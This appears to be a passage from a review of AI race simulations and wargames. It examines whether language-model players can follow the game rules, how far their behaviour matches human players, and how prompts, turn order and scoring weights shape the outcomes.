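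*Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) uses a more demanding test, treating the simulation of a social media user as a forecasting problem. The model has to predict how that particular person would respond to a given post, and it can fail even if it sounds entirely human.

### Prompts, schedules and information

In *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, Li and Tao (2026) argue that a simulated society can be unconvincing even when its individual agents are convincing. Results may depend on the wording of a prompt, the order in which agents act, or what the modeller tells them at the start. In the notation Xₜ₊₁ = F(Xₜ, α, ξₜ), the prompt and the version of the language model belong among the parameters α, and the order of action is part of F. Modellers often treat all of these as technical details and leave them out of their sensitivity analysis.

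How fast a simulated race escalates can depend on whether the agents act simultaneously or in turn. Suppose two laboratories both plan a release in December, and each follows the rule "announce a date one month before your rival's latest date". If they act simultaneously, both announce November in the first round and October in the second. If they take turns, the first announces November and the second October, then the first announces September and the second August. After two rounds, the second laboratory has brought its release forward by four months instead of two. Real companies follow neither schedule, so the rate of escalation a modeller reports may be an artefact of the schedule used in the simulation.

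Li and Tao also distinguish between information that exists and information that an agent has. A modeller who pastes an announcement into every prompt has assumed that everyone read it immediately. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the risk of disaster depended on whether teams knew one another's capability. A prompt that lists every company's progress gives the players this knowledge, whether or not the modeller intended it.

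Policies raise a similar problem. In a real AI race, an auditor might delay a release or impose a fine. If the simulated auditor is only a sentence in the prompt, the simulation tests how the language model responds to that sentence. Li and Tao want modellers to write such mechanisms as explicit rules that outsiders can inspect and change one at a time.

Li and Tao's position paper supports these warnings with arguments and citations but no new experiment. It answers two objections. Some researchers expect realistic societies to follow once individual agents are realistic enough. Li and Tao reply that a better agent still needs incentives, constraints and information, which the modeller supplies. Others worry that explicit rules will bring back the rigidity of older agent-based models. Li and Tao accept this tension but point out that leaving out the rules only moves the assumptions into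 the prompts, where they are harder to find.

Realistic group behavior does not guarantee realistic agents. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) reports that, in repeated social dilemmas on networks, LLM agents resembled people as a group but not as individuals.

### Rehearsals for human studies

Anthis and colleagues (2025) make the general case for simulations with language-model agents in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*. According to Pham and colleagues' summary of this position, such simulations are easiest to defend for pilot and exploratory work, unless someone has validated them against the relevant population. Larooij and Törnberg criticise these simulations but also see a role for them in trying out ideas quickly.

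Piloting an experiment with language models is reasonable because, if the models mislead the researchers, the results from human participants in the second stage will usually reveal the error. The instructions in the race experiment gave the wrong average length for a race, and a rehearsal with a good language model might have caught the mistake before 471 people signed up.

Pham and colleagues cite mixed evidence on whether language models behave like people. Aher and colleagues found that the models reproduced the main findings of three human experiments but were unrealistically accurate in a fourth. Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes simulated market experiments and reproduced the broad differences between conditions, but the models' strategies varied less than people's do. Researchers can therefore use such agents to find possible outcomes, but should not conclude much from an outcome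 that does not appear.

### An audit of one small model

Pham and colleagues ran the race of Fernández Domingos and Han with language models as the players. Before interpreting any moves, they tested whether a model could follow the game. They put 41 questions, worded in several ways, to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and collected 685 answers:

| Task | Correct answers |
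|---|---|
| Look up the payoff for one round | 100.0% |
| Recall a rule | 97.4% |
| Score the end of a race | 53.3% |
| Reconstruct the current state | 37.0% |
| Work out the state after a move | 22.2% |
| Calculate an expected payoff | 16.7% |

Suppose a company has taken 4.5 steps and its rival 5. If the company plays Unsafe, which is worth one and a half steps, and the rival plays Safe, which is worth one, they both reach 6. A player who cannot do this sum may know the rules but cannot use them. Showing the model a correct calculation helped, but it still answered about a quarter of the questions wrongly.

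These failures may matter less during a race than they appear to in the table. The program keeps the score and includes the current state in each prompt, so the player does not have to remember it. But the player still has to work out where a choice might lead, and the model did worst at that. The percentages also come from only about seven distinct questions per task on average.

Pham and colleagues then tested whether help with arithmetic would change players' behaviour. In 30 races, each player received a card showing what every combination of moves would earn in the current round, how far it would advance the company and how much risk it would add. In 30 matching races, players had no card. Players chose Unsafe in 52.0 per cent of decisions without the card and 60.8 per cent with it.

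The confidence intervals for the two figures overlap. If the two sets of races were independent, the intervals would imply a difference of about nine points, plus or minus nine, so the card may have had little effect. Only 3.3 per cent of first-round choices changed. Most of the difference appeared later, after the players had responded to each other's moves.

The card's arithmetic is correct but may not be neutral, because it draws attention to the extra points that Unsafe earns in every round, while the prize comes only at the end. Average earnings were almost the same with the card (42.2 points) as without it (42.8), so there is no sign that it helped the players choose better.

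In another test, the researchers set the same game in eight stories and replaced the words "Safe" and "Unsafe" with the letters P and Q. Six of the stories produced different play from a plain description when P stood for Safe, but none did when Q stood for Safe. Swapping the letters should make no difference to a player who understands the game. However, which letter stood for Safe was tied to the order of the repetitions, so something else may also have differed. The model also got only 12.5 per cent of state updates right in this version.

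The audit shows that correct recall of the rules is not enough to qualify a model as a player. It covered only this model, so it does not settle what stronger models understand. Pham and colleagues compared seven other models with people, but none had taken the full test.

### The same average with different players

The seven models each played against copies of themselves. Their average rates of unsafe play over the first five rounds ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human rate of 56 per cent, at 54 per cent.

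Pham and colleagues also sorted the human players into four groups, using features such as the first move, the response to the rival and the tendency to repeat a choice. They then assigned each model's races to the most similar group:

| Players | Average unsafe play | Cautious starters | Aggressive starters or reciprocators | Catch-up players | Persisters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 56% | 39.0% | 49.9% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
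| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 51.7% | 33.3% | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 99.2% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 0% | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% |

GPT-5.4-nano is the only model with races in all four groups, but its races are split among them in different proportions from people's. The groups are not sharply separated. A second method, which looked for dense clusters of similar races, could not place 52 per cent of GPT-5.4-nano's races in any cluster. When the researchers tried to predict each choice from the state of the race, the rival's last move carried 48 per cent of the predictive weight for people and 7 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano. Neither set of choices was easy to predict, so these weights should be interpreted cautiously.

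The spread matters because two industries with the same average can respond differently to the same rule. Suppose companies in both industries cut corners 54 per cent of the time. In the first, 54 per cent of companies always do it and the rest never do. In the second, every company decides at random each month, with a 54 per cent chance of cutting corners. A regulator who closes any company that cuts corners in all of its first five months would close 54 per cent of the first industry and about 5 per cent of the second (0.54⁵ ≈ 0.046). The regulator could not predict which would happen from a simulation that matched only the average.

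The comparison is slightly unfair because each model played under one standard prompt, while the human sample contained hundreds of people. One person who played sixty races would probably also show less variety than that sample. A modeller could mix several language models to get closer to the human spread, but that would be calibration, and the mixture would then need to be tested on races that were not used to choose it.

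A modeller can also adjust the average level of unsafe play almost at will. Pham and colleagues gave the model players one of six descriptions of the company's executive, from very cautious to very fond of risk. Changing the description from the most cautious to the most risk-loving raised unsafe play by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points, depending on the model. Human players' measured attitudes to risk had almost no relation to how they played. If a researcher can choose the description after seeing the human average, matching that average doesn't show that the models behave like people.

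Another problem is that a model that plays the game better than people do could be a worse substitute for them. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe in practically every decision when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and practically never when it was 90 per cent. Since it chose Unsafe in one-third of its decisions overall, it must have played safe at 60 per cent as well. Against a copy of itself, this is close to the best strategy under the game's payoffs. Opus may have worked this out, or it may simply have reacted to a large number next to the word "risk". Either way, its play differed from that of people, who hardly changed theirs between risk levels.

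Researchers who use language models in a pilot study face the same difficulty. When the maximum risk rose from 60 to 90 per cent, unsafe play fell from 72 to 54 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash but rose from 50 to 57 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano. Neither model's results would have led a researcher to expect what people did, and each figure comes from only ten races.

The results from these models do not settle the dispute about the number of competitors either. In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84, 87 and 84 per cent of the time. Adding a player also changes the payoffs and lengthens the prompt, so these figures do not isolate the effect of an extra rival.

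### Models in the role of their developers

In a prototype from 2026, language models play a much freer game. Claude plays Anthropic, GPT plays OpenAI, Gemini plays Google DeepMind, and DeepSeek's chat model plays DeepSeek. They compete for computing power, capital and influence under simulated governments of the United States and China. Each turn represents a year, in which a company can send messages to the others and take up to two actions, such as buying computing power, lobbying its government or weakening a competitor.

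Three juries, each made up of a Claude, a GPT and a Gemini model, run much of the simulation. The first checks whether a proposed move is allowed and in character. The second scores the world's prosperity and each company's conduct. The third adjusts the two governments' values.

The builders ran the simulation dozens of times, for three turns each. In a scenario with a breakthrough in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as intended), the companies tended to become more open. When governments took partial control of the industry, the companies concentrated on resources. Prosperity scores were higher in runs where the companies exchanged more messages. The builders call these observations preliminary and say that three turns are too few to support claims about a long-run equilibrium.

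They also found that the outcome depended heavily on how they scored the players. In simplified form, a company's score is

score = w × (resources) + (1 − w) × (conduct)

where a formula measures resources and the jury rates conduct. Suppose buying more computing power adds 10 to resources and takes 4 from conduct, while holding back adds 2 to resources and 4 to conduct. With w = 0.7, buying is worth 5.8 and holding back 2.6. With w = 0.3, buying is worth 0.2 and holding back 3.4. A player who wants a high score should race in the first case and show restraint in the second. In the prototype, a heavier weight on the formula did favour buying and investing, and a heavier weight on conduct favoured restraint and honest messages.

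This suggests that the models respond to the goal they are given, which is useful to know when designing such a game. It does not show which goal an actual company has. To find the right weight, the builders would need to study the companies' past decisions, and they might then be able to predict whether a company would race without the simulation.

Other results are hard to separate from the set-up. Claude improved its score the most, but a Claude model was on the jury that rated conduct, and no DeepSeek model was. The builders took the companies' starting values partly from a language model and adjusted some by hand. Values can move by at most five points a year on a scale of 100, so no company could change its values by more than 15 points in three turns. Most importantly, the list of actions includes no safety testing, no delayed release and no formal agreement to slow down. A company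 can be more or less eager for computing power, but it cannot do what most AI policy proposals would require of it.

Claude has learned from public text about Anthropic, and Anthropic's training shaped how it behaves, but neither gives it access to the company's private deliberations. If Claude played Anthropic as a careful company, it might be repeating how Anthropic describes itself.

Researchers can still use the prototype to find questions to study. DeepSeek's model, for instance, kept becoming more open and democratic, despite the values it started with. The builders suspect that the rules reward this behaviour, or that China would benefit if American companies slowed down to work on alignment. A researcher could change the rules to test the first idea and ask specialists on Chinese policy about the second.

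### Forty-three games with people

People have played a similar game, *Intelligence Rising*, for years. Teams represent governments and technology companies racing towards radically transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Each turn, a team decides how to direct its research and chooses up to two policy actions, which it can invent freely. A facilitator decides the outcome.

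*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024. In at least ten of them, most participants worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15 most were training to do so. These players give the game an advantage over the prototype because they can lie, lose their tempers and bring in knowledge that nobody has written down.

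Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) list twelve recurring patterns in their preprint. Spying and cyberattacks were common. Companies emphasised safety when talking to governments but often gave it less priority internally. Alliances usually formed along national lines. The losing side sometimes used military force to stop the other from deploying its AI. Cooperation was difficult and usually required governments to step in.

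These patterns come from three facilitators, who also helped design the game and write the paper. Facilitators were supposed to complete a form after each game, but only 17 of the 43 games have one. Each facilitator reread their own forms and some reports to clients, then wrote answers to three broad questions. A fourth author led a session where the facilitators grouped the answers. The patterns are therefore organised recollections, described with words like "often" and "generally" instead of counts. The forms also had questions about eleven themes chosen in advance, including espionage and competition for researchers, and facilitators are more likely to remember what they were asked about.

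Forty-three games therefore provide much less evidence than 43 independent observations would. If n games fall into groups of m with the same facilitator, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of ρ, they contain about as much information as

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent games. With 43 games, about 14 per facilitator and a correlation of 0.3, this is roughly nine. (The correlation is only an example, since nobody has measured it.) The formula also ignores what all three facilitators have in common. They learned from one another's games, and they used the same rules.

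Some patterns are partly built into those rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game so that companies race ahead and create problems for governments unless the governments act early. They report that government policy was usually slow and reactive. This result is informative because players could have acted early and mostly didn't, but the same players might have looked far-sighted in a game where problems arose more slowly.

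Recurrence shows that, under the game's rules, well-informed players with different backgrounds keep arriving at similar stories. Those stories are therefore worth preparing for, and an official who has played through a theft of AI software may handle a real one better. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that the game is mainly for teaching, which doesn't require it to forecast anything. The game gives no estimate of how often real races would lead to sabotage or war.

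The language-model prototype's builders noticed several of the same patterns in their runs as in games played by people, including national blocs and destabilising races. This agreement is less impressive than it would be if the language models' behaviour were independent of the people's. The prototype assigns each company to a parent state and ties its values to that state's, so the blocs are there from the start. The language models may also have learned from published accounts of such games.

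### From simulated laboratories to real ones

A new report might claim, based on a simulation like the prototype, that a private channel between AI laboratories would make them race less. The first question is whether the simulated channel resembles a real one. In the prototype, companies always tell the truth about their actions, whereas real competitors can bluff, and competition law may limit what they can discuss.

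The report should then show that the players could follow the game. It should audit the exact models and prompts used in the simulation, with separate scores for recalling the rules and for working out the consequences of a move. It should also audit any jurors, though it would be safer to do without them where possible, for example by measuring the race in purchases of computing power, which a program can count.

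The researchers should then vary details that ought not to matter, by rewording the prompts, changing the order of moves and calling the companies A, B, C and D. If the effect disappears when the real names are removed, it probably came from what people have written about those companies. A *negative control* is especially informative. One group of players gets the channel, and another gets a channel that carries only remarks about the weather. If both groups race less, the cause is not the exchange of useful information. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) calls for robustness checks on such simulations in general. The researchers should report every run, not just a few interesting transcripts, and do enough runs to show how much the results vary.

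Passing all these tests would establish a result about language models. To extend it to people, the researchers should give human players the same rules and see whether the channel affects them similarly. They should compare the variety of strategies and the responses to a rival as well as the average.

The most convincing test of whether a simulation applies to real laboratories would be to forecast what they do. Before a company responds to a rival's release, the researchers would publish the simulation's prediction, such as whether the company will bring forward its own release within three months. They would then compare the accuracy of these forecasts with that of a simple rule, such as "the company will keep to its announced date". Past events would be a poor substitute because a language model may have learned their outcomes. Releases are frequent enough to build up a record of forecasts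 within a few years.

Such a record would still concern responses to releases, and none of the laboratories in it would have had the channel. The researchers would need evidence about the channel from elsewhere, perhaps from industries where competitors already share accident reports, or from interviews with the people who decide when to release a system. If officials plan to act on the claim, the conditions Luo and colleagues set for using language-model simulations in policy also apply.
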